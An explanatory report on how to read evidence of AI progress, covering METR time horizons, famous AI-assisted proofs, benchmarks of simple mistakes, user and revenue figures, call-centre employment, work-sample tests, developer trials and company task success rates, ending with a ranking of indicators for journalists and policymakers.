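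A rough projection shows how much the growth rate matters. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, a little over six times the 27-hour horizon of November 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about nine months. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, it would get there only about four months later. But if the doubling time returned to seven months, it would take about 18 months, even starting from METR's original estimate.

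None of these dates would show when an AI could replace someone for a month. Kwa notes that most months-long projects require people to work together, while METR's 2025 tasks were all self-contained and required no interaction with people. The trend is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-specified, checkable software and research tasks. It is much weaker evidence of what any one model can do today, or how fast AI is improving at work that depends on judgement and other people.

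## Famous feats, user numbers, revenue and jobs

Many people form their view of AI without seeing benchmark scores or time horizons. They hear that a model has proved a famous theorem, see a screenshot of one miscounting coffee mugs, or read that an AI company has gained millions of users. These signals don't come from a fixed set of tasks, so the public usually can't see how often the model failed or what else affected the number of users.

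### What a famous feat establishes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted the proof.

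A feat like this sets a lower bound on what AI can do with enough money and help, and it can correct people who underestimate AI. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions that includes this one.

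A famous feat gives a lower bound on what AI can do. It is natural to mistake this for the typical level, because the same inference usually works for people. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says an earlier AI proof would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal". Anyone who won that prize could almost certainly also teach calculus and count the mugs in a photograph. An AI model with one of these abilities doesn't reliably have the others. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

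Contests have clearer conditions than research. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI system worked without tools or internet access for two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did. Scientific American reports that three former medallists graded its proofs and that it scored 35 out of 42, which only 26 of 630 contestants beat. In July 2026, the news agency AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores at that year's event. A perfect score is strong evidence of skill at short problems whose solutions the setters already know. But a rise from 35 points to 42 can't measure how much models improved in that year, because 42 is the maximum score.

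### Success rates, costs and human help

An observer needs to know how many problems a model tried to judge how often it succeeds, but companies often leave this number out. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

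OpenAI gave more information in October, when it released a much larger collection of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model attempted. The success rate depends on what counts as a success.

| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
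| A full solution, by OpenAI's count | About 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4% |

Even 4% is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, but it doesn't mean that a mathematician who brings the model an open problem should expect an answer. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45%, but the rates are comparable only if the two sets of problems were equally hard. Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and they consider this normal for research at this level.

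Counting the failures also raises the cost per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much, OpenAI spent about 11 times that amount per problem with a published result, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. The average is also a poor guide to the cost of the collection's most famous result, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, because OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure to produce it.

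A single feat can cost far more. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If a feat cost $3 million and that cost fell five- to tenfold a year, as the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has, it would take three and a half to five years to fall to $1,000. That trend comes from much easier tasks, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how long a feat may stay too expensive for ordinary users.

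Human help is harder to quantify. In his account of the Riemann proof, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the AI used for Navier–Stokes.

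People can also help by choosing which answers to show. OpenAI says in *first proof submissions*, its entries to a mathematics challenge for AI, that its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies and asked the model to clarify proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they presented the best of a few attempts, picked by human judgement. The company acknowledged that this process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. The help doesn't make the mathematics less correct, but someone without an expert to steer the model and select its answers should expect worse results.

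### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam measures how dependably a model does things that people find easy, which is almost the opposite of a feat. Kelly and colleagues collected popular social media posts in which newly released models made elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds, each testing a single skill. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

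A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expert knowledge. Finally, a failure had to have "Shock Value", meaning that it would look absurd in a model otherwise so capable. The final test has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants.

The strict score requires a model to answer every variant in a family correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of the 18 models tested scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but 80.5% to 92.4% on the strict score, averaging 85.8%.

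The fall is smaller than the single-try score alone would suggest. If a model had a 97% chance on each answer, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. Its actual average is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. Visual perception accounts for 73% of all the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text.

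Yet when allowed four tries, the five best models succeeded at least once in every family, so they were capable but unreliable. That unreliability matters a great deal to a business that wants to automate a task without checking each result, but much less to someone who can quickly spot a wrong answer.

These figures probably overstate the error rate on easy, everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that a model had answered wrong. The selection was mild, though, because one wrong answer in 20 was enough for a question to qualify, and the five models included a small, fast one.

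### When one silly mistake stands for the whole

A screenshot of one mistake, the kind that inspired the exam, is poor evidence that AI is weak in general, though people often treat it as proof. If a million people each ask a simple question and the model gets 99.9% right, it makes 1,000 mistakes. If it gets 90% right, it makes 100,000. The funniest mistake might look the same in both cases, so someone who sees only that mistake can't tell a very reliable model from a poor one.

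Repeated failures are better evidence, but only of a particular weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave eight models 2,876 questions about images and found that all eight failed the same 16% in all three runs. Among counting questions, the share was 61.8%. These results don't include GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the benchmark later and ranked first outright on 11 of the 21 visual skills tested.

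*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests models' intuitive judgements about images and sorts 8,573 failures by cause. It attributes 53% to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces, and 41% to inferring things the image doesn't show directly, such as a hidden quantity or someone's intention. Only 5% came from abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A model that miscounts mugs probably shares a known weakness with other models, and the mistake is very little evidence of whether it can prove theorems or fix software.

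People make silly mistakes too, so a claim that AI fails where people succeed needs a human score for comparison. *FlowBench* (2026) tested judgements about the positions of objects in a scene. On questions about whether objects lay within a certain distance, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, was once advertised as a test on which ordinary people beat every model. Its human baseline of 83.7% comes from only nine people, and its makers have since struck out the claim.

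### User numbers

A user count measures how widely a product is used. Companies usually report active users, the number of accounts that someone used at least once in a day, week or month. A person who asks for one recipe a week adds as much to a weekly count as a programmer who runs agents all day. The monthly count for any product is also at least as high as the weekly one.

A chatbot's user count can rise without any change in the model. For example, a company might have a chatbot with 200 million weekly users and add it to an email program with 1.5 billion users, a fifth of whom click on it in a typical week. If the two groups don't overlap, the count rises by 300 million to 500 million. A chart would show 2.5 times as many AI users, though the company only put the same chatbot in front of more people. Dropping a subscription fee can have a similar effect, and a company with patient investors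 can keep its chatbot free for years even if it loses money on every free user.

User numbers can also level off while AI ability rises, because a product that most internet users have already tried can't keep doubling its audience. The most capable models may have no public users at all. When OpenAI published its October proofs, it was still preparing to release the model that produced them, so hundreds of new mathematical results had no effect on that model's user count.

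### Revenue

Revenue is closer to a measure of usefulness, since customers have to think a product is worth its price. However, the figure in a headline is often annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this can be far above what it has earned. If a company takes in $1 billion in January and grows 10% a month, December's revenue is about $2.9 billion, or $34 billion annualised, but its revenue for the calendar year is about $21 billion.

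Falling prices, by contrast, can make revenue understate growth in AI use. If a company cuts its price by 80%, customers must buy five times as much to keep revenue level. Someone who saw the flat revenue might conclude that demand had stalled, although people were using five times as much AI.

Investors' money can make revenue a poor guide to what customers are willing to pay. A start-up might charge customers $20 a month each for an AI service, pay a model developer $30 for the computation and cover the difference with investors' money. The developer receives $30 of revenue per customer, but the customers have shown only that they will pay $20. If the investors stop covering the difference and the start-up raises its price to meet its costs, some of that revenue will disappear even though the model is as capable as before. Long contracts can instead hide progress, because a customer may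 keep paying for an old product for a year after a better one appears.

A better model normally attracts more users and revenue if everything else stays the same. To use either figure as evidence of ability, an observer would have to check that the price, the distribution and the definition of the figure had stayed roughly constant. Spending by existing customers is better evidence than total revenue.

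### What call centres show about jobs

Call centres are an obvious place to look for AI's effects on employment, since much of the work is answering questions in text or speech. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The Philippine industry association says that its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. These figures could support confident but opposite headlines about AI's effect on jobs.

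Both can be true, because one covers the world since 2023, while the other covers one country in a single year and includes back-office work. Companies may also have moved jobs from rich countries to the Philippines.

Researchers can't work out AI's effect on call-centre jobs from the 5.3% global decline alone. They would also need to estimate how many people call centres would employ without AI. The industry had grown for more than a decade. If it would otherwise have kept growing by 2% a year, employment is now roughly 10% below where it would have been, almost twice the reported fall. But if companies had overhired before the peak and would have cut 5% of jobs anyway, AI's effect is close to zero.

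Similarly, the Philippine increase of 60,000 doesn't show that AI had no effect, since the increase might have been 100,000 without it. AI might even have caused some of the growth, for instance if translation tools let Filipino workers serve customers in more languages.

The number of workers a call centre needs is

workers = contacts × share handled by people × time per contact ÷ working time per person

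If AI handles a fifth of all customer service contacts, but cheaper service leads customers to get in touch 20% more often, employment falls by only 4% (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). If AI also takes the easiest contacts, so that those left for human staff take 10% longer on average, employment rises by nearly 6%. AI handles the same share of contacts in both cases, so whether employment rises or falls doesn't by itself show how much AI can do.

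A stronger test would compare companies that adopted AI early with similar companies that didn't, after checking that employment in both groups had followed the same trend beforehand. If employment then fell 8% among adopters and 3% among the others, the difference of 5 percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of AI's effect. The estimate could still be wrong, because companies already planning to cut staff may be more inclined to buy AI, and adopters may win customers from the others. Records of how many contacts AI resolved without a person would help separate these explanations.

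### Why effects on the economy lag behind ability

Even if a model could do a whole job tomorrow, employment would not change right away. A company has to test the model, connect it to company records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and wait for existing contracts to end. If the company then reduces staff only by not replacing people who leave, and a fifth leave each year, its workforce can shrink by at most 20% in the first year. Employment figures therefore partly reflect decisions about models that are already out of date.

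Some researchers expect such delays to govern AI's effects for a long time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. The idea comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. In a heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

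In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) recounts an example from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. To use invented numbers, if discovery takes three years and trials and approval take seven, a tenfold speed-up in discovery shortens the total from ten years to 7.3, which makes the whole process less than 1.4 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as fixed and want institutions to reform.

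They contrast their position with the view that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. A proponent of that view could reply that AI may do much of the organisational work itself, or that new companies built around AI may replace slow ones before the slow ones adapt. Neither would make patients in a trial respond faster to a drug, but much office work has no such physical limit.

Mathematics offers some support to both sides. The Riemann proof came only six months after OpenAI first solved a fairly well-known open problem, and computers took over the slow job of checking whether the argument was correct. But human understanding is now the slow step. Williams reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere, and expects mathematicians to spend months studying it.

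Small effects on employment in 2026 can't settle the dispute, because adoption would lag behind ability at first on either view. It would be more informative to measure the delay between a model's first success at a kind of work and its routine use for that work, and to see whether the delay shrinks with each generation of models.

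## Which indicators best predict performance in real work

Sales and employment figures arrive late and depend on much besides AI's ability, so observers need earlier signals. Some come from tests, and others from people who have watched AI do actual jobs. Researchers can learn which signals to trust only by checking each one against results in real work, and they have rarely done so.

### What a fair test of prediction needs

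To test fairly whether a benchmark's scores predict how much AI-written code a company can use, someone would have to measure the outcome outside the benchmark, for instance by counting how much of each model's code the company keeps. They would need results for several models or dates, and they would have to write down their prediction before seeing those results.

When only a few models are compared, a useless score can appear to predict performance by chance. A score unrelated to the outcome would put three models in the right order one time in six, but six models only one time in 720. Choosing a benchmark after seeing the results is just as risky, because an analyst can search many benchmarks for one that fits. With five models and 50 useless benchmarks that are unrelated to one another, there is about a one in three chance that at least one puts the models in exactly the right order.

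The score should also predict performance in real work better than the model's release date does. Newer models are usually better at most things, so a benchmark that only sorts models by age adds no information beyond the release date.

Few benchmarks come close to passing such a test. Bean and colleagues found 23 comparisons with more realistic settings in their review, but even these were not forecasts. Each of the studies described below meets only some of the requirements.

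### Why agreement among benchmarks does not show usefulness

Scores on different benchmarks are so closely correlated that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can summarise them in one number. Epoch AI reports that the logarithm of METR's time horizon also tracked the index closely until models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure. This agreement is good evidence that the tests measure a common ability, but it doesn't show how useful that ability is at work.

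School exams pose the same problem. Pupils who do well in chemistry tend to do well in history and French, so the exams have something in common, but someone would have to track how the pupils perform at work to find out whether the best ones make good shop managers. Mathematically, two tests can have a correlation of 0.79 with each other, the average in Zhu's data, even if neither correlates with performance at work.

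Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and can be marked quickly. The common factor behind their scores may therefore partly reflect an ability to do such tasks, which are only part of most jobs. Epoch AI treats the link between its index and real-world impact as an open question. Its polling shows that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

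### Work samples

Employers often ask applicants to do a small piece of the job, and several benchmarks test AI the same way. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI) uses office tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the United States economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts then compare the AI's result with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is usually the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties, so a score of 50% means that the AI's work is roughly as good as the professionals', not that AI can do half of their job.

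The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on complete projects from freelancing platforms. People compare the AI's work with what a paid freelancer delivered and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work.

Both benchmarks appeared in autumn 2025. The best model won or tied about 48% of comparisons on GDPval, while the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects to an acceptable standard. An observer at the time could have cited the first result to argue that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, or the second to argue that it could do almost none of their work. GDPval's tasks took a professional about seven hours on average and came with the necessary files, whereas the freelance projects averaged about 29 hours and many involved video, animation or 3D design. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so neither figure describes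 their present level.

More recent results vary just as widely. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the person in charge of the project would accept them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. On Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by lawyers, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.4%, though its 5.4-point margin of error overlaps with those of the models below it.

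*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor, which sells AI evaluation and training services, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of its accounting tasks. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got every answer right in 20 attempts across four tasks, each in under ten minutes.

| Work sample | What the AI has to produce | Best result reported | Date |
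|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office work from 44 occupations | 48% won or tied against professionals | Autumn 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 2.5% acceptable | Autumn 2025 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes that a software project would accept | 49.1% | November 2026 |
| Harvey LAB | Legal memos and edited contracts | 27.4% | Late 2026 |
| Simplified accounting tasks | Answers to four well-defined tasks | 100% | October 2026 |

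The scores aren't comparable because the tasks and marking standards differ. But a law firm and an accountancy firm that each looked up a Mercor result for their own profession would get opposite impressions of AI.

The accounting study also shows how hard it is to choose a fair human baseline. Its accountants were right only 37% of the time, too low a rate for a firm to keep its clients. The test probably understates what junior staff achieve in an office, where they know the client, ask colleagues questions and have a senior check their work. Barton begins from the related puzzle that benchmark scores have risen sharply, yet AI seems to have added little, if anything, to productivity growth in the United States.

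Some researchers test AI on a whole job instead of a sample of tasks. Epoch AI's favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. A single café can't provide a success rate, but running it involves the suppliers, customers and surprises that a benchmark leaves out.

### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

In a real software project, a repair that passes SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests would also have to satisfy a maintainer, a programmer who decides which changes to merge into the shared code. To measure the difference between these two standards, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

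Reviewers also disagree about good human work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the bug.

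The evidence that the benchmark overstates the speed of progress is much weaker. Across the five models, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. When METR kept only the models that had set records, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. An observer should therefore discount the benchmark's scores heavily, but has little reason to discount how fast they rise.

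METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. The study also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this on 27 bugs and found one exception. The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in its audits are a larger problem, because they can make a model's score lower than it would be if maintainers judged its changes.

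### Trials with working developers

AI can write a correct change and still slow the developer down. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

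On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, programmers in one trial thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them can therefore show a saving when AI slowed the work. Benchmarks were no better a guide, since the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. The trial covered one generation of tools and an unusual group of users, so it can't show how AI affects programmers in general.

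METR later repeated the exercise with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these models do speed developers up materially, but that the raw data understate the speedup. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all 100, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks on which AI helps, AI appears to save only 14%.

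The follow-up was also difficult because developers now often run several agents at once. If three agents work side by side for two hours each, the developer finishes three tasks in two hours, but timing each task separately would show no gain. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. This change in how people use AI has weakened the best available kind of evidence at a time when AI seems to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up. METR now considers its original method unreliable and is exploring others, such as automated analysis of agents' work logs.

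### What OpenAI's records show

Companies that use AI every day can record what happens to the tasks they give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports such records for the company's own researchers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

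Agents' success depended greatly on the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models for users. A manager could not use a single percentage to decide what to delegate, even inside one company with mostly technical staff.

These are rates of unaided completion, which some readers mistook for rates of success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), on the technology site TechRadar, says that agents fail 75% of the harder coding tasks. Agents may have completed some of those tasks after a person stepped in. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an eWeek article about an earlier OpenAI report, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If 35 tasks in 100 succeed unaided and another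 40 succeed with help, a headline could accurately give either 35% or 75%.

The records have other weaknesses. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that the success charts in the earlier report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, such a chart shows 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may hand over harder ones as they come to trust the agents. That would hold the success rate down even as the agents improve. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, only partly corrects for this.

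Johnston and colleagues found signs of such a change among Codex's individual users. In the first half of 2026, the share who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This figure counts users who submitted such tasks and doesn't show whether Codex completed them. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the two lead outside academics were its paid contractors.

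More activity doesn't necessarily mean more research either. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but eWeek notes that the researchers also had much more computing power, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

### The share of code that AI writes

AI companies often announce what proportion of their code AI now writes. Programmers also spend much of their time deciding what to build, reviewing code and talking to colleagues, so a company whose AI writes 90% of its code isn't necessarily working about ten times as fast. Suppose programmers spend 30% of the week writing code. If AI wrote all of it instantly, the team would get through its work 1.43 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). If checking the AI's code took up half of the time saved, the figure would be 1.18, even though AI would still be writing 100% of the code.

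Google DeepMind's experience fits this arithmetic. In October 2026 it reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in a November interview Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The effect may have grown quickly, or it may be real but too small to stand out from the earlier trend.

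Narayanan expects the pattern to hold more widely. AI now writes nearly all the code for many software teams, and by his account these teams release new versions moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He argues that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that even if every task were automated, people would still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down as an instruction. He accepts that AI research may not follow the same course as software, but the software teams do show that AI's share of the code can approach its maximum without an explosion in output.

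### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Naam argues that company records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, forecasters' projections that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons are 33 times as long as his estimates from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The projections in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times as long.

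The projection for the best models on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also says OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

Critics have questioned his choice of the ECI, and much of the gap seems to come from that conversion. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, but at 50% success. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 5.2 hours at 80%. OpenAI's 12 minutes is shorter than that by a factor of 26, instead of 133.

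Task lengths may also be measured differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company may estimate how long a task would take its own staff. On a handful of its own software problems, METR once found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that counts as 12 minutes inside OpenAI could therefore count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale.

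Some company tasks may be impossible, for example because an idea doesn't work or a file is missing. If 15% are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the same curve as before, this shortens the 80% horizon by about four-fifths, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon.

Together, these differences could account for most or all of the gap. But office work also involves unfamiliar context and impossible requests, so Naam's 12 minutes is a much better guide than 26.7 hours to what an agent will do there reliably and unaided.

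His claim about speed is weaker. METR's formula can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons if we treat every task in a group as having the group's geometric midpoint length (about 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 for the other).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
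| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moves, as Naam found, though it lies far outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which isn't far from the 3.6 months METR reports for its own tasks. On this evidence, agents are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks at OpenAI, but they remain unreliable because their failures on short tasks are disappearing slowly.

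Another possibility is that Anthropic is well ahead of both companies in Naam's data. He used little or no information from Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable records, and METR had to withhold most of the Anthropic evidence it found most informative. Naam calls that secrecy irresponsible. Until Anthropic publishes success rates for its staff's tasks, outsiders can't tell whether his ratios hold for the company with the leading models.

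### How much of the economy benchmarks cover

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns software and AI research. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how much of the work in other fields is covered by benchmarks. Mercor chose 29 public benchmarks that test AI on realistic work and on which no model yet scores near the maximum. An AI model matched each benchmark question to tasks from the 18,797 that the US Department of Labor lists for 923 occupations. A task counted as covered if at least five questions matched it.

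Only 924 tasks, or about 5%, passed, and they belonged to 208 occupations. Using estimates of how long workers spend on each task, Mercor concluded that 90% of American working hours go to tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. Benchmarks covered at least one task in 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They covered lawyers' work heavily but barely covered the work of legal secretaries, although AI could affect both.

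The 90% figure is probably too high. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks lowers the estimate of coverage, and it limited the number of benchmarks for each group of occupations. Leaving out saturated benchmarks also removed some of the work that AI does best. The figure also depends on the unit used to measure work. Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as covering most of the work activities in its 44 occupations, but an activity is a much broader category than a task. Many of the uncovered hours go to physical work, such as cooking or building, that a software agent couldn't do.

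Mercor gains if customers believe benchmarks are scarce. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million, partly to expand its evaluation business. But *AI Agents for Human Work*, by researchers outside the company, reaches a similar conclusion. It maps other benchmarks to occupations and finds they concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

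If benchmarks reflect a general ability, a model that improves at accounting and law may well improve at a legal secretary's job too, so low coverage is not evidence that AI does badly at the remaining work. But for most occupations, which are without a benchmark, this improvement is a guess, and the range of results among the professions that have one suggests that the guess could be far off.

### Ranking the indicators

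An indicator can be good evidence that AI is improving but poor evidence of what it can do today. The table therefore ranks seven indicators separately for the direction, speed and level of AI's ability. The indicator ranked 1 has the best evidence behind it.

| Indicator | Direction | Speed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Time horizon | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Work samples | 3 | 4 | 3 |
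| Company success rates by task length | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert review of AI's work | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Trials with workers | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| AI's share of code | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Breadth matters most when judging whether performance is rising or falling. A composite index draws on dozens of tests, so a fault in one is unlikely to make a decline look like a rise. The other indicators mostly show the same trend, so its direction is the safest of the three conclusions.

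The time horizon ranks first for measuring the speed of progress because its unit has a meaning outside the test, and its slope has held up despite large changes to the estimates of human time. Like the composite index, it mainly measures work that a computer can check. Company success rates measure real assignments, but OpenAI's cover only one company and seven months. If several companies published such rates for a few years, those rates should rank first.

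The order is almost reversed for predicting the level of performance. A composite index has no unit that an employer could use, while OpenAI's success rates cover current models and tasks that somebody needed done. Blind review by maintainers has a stronger design, but METR tested models that are now more than a year old. A randomised trial would rank above both if researchers could run one with current models and without losing the tasks on which AI helps most. The existing trials are either out of date or biased, so they come fourth.

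OpenAI's records could also be used to test forecasts made in advance, a kind of test that researchers have neglected. Between March and October, the odds of unaided success on four-to-eight-hour tasks grew 3.6-fold. If they grow as much again in the next seven months, the success rate will reach about 66% by May 2027. Anyone who believes that a benchmark predicts real work could publish a different forecast based on it now, then compare both with the actual success rate.

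## How journalists and policymakers should weight the indicators

The right indicator depends on the question, so journalists and officials should decide what they want to know before they pick a number. For each of five common questions, the table lists the best available indicator and the one that most often misleads.

| Question | Best indicator | Usual misleading indicator | Direction of its error |
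|---|---|---|---|
| Has the frontier moved? | One version of a composite index, followed over time | The record score on an old benchmark | Understates progress once the benchmark is saturated |
| Is progress speeding up? | The slopes of a composite index and the time horizon, read together | A cluster of famous feats | Usually overstates the speed-up |
| Is this model better than that one? | An outsider's test of both, with new questions and the same harness and budget | Each company's own best score | Overstates the model whose maker chose the test |
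| Will it change this job? | Success rates on real tasks from that job, sorted by length | A score on the profession's exam | Usually overstates how much of the job AI can do |
| Is it dangerous enough to regulate? | Expert tests of the specific danger, with good tools and a large budget | Training compute | Understates efficient new models and overstates large old ones |

Most readers will understand a comparison with familiar models better than a gain stated in index points. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* puts the frontier's average yearly gain at about 0.6 units on the index's original scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

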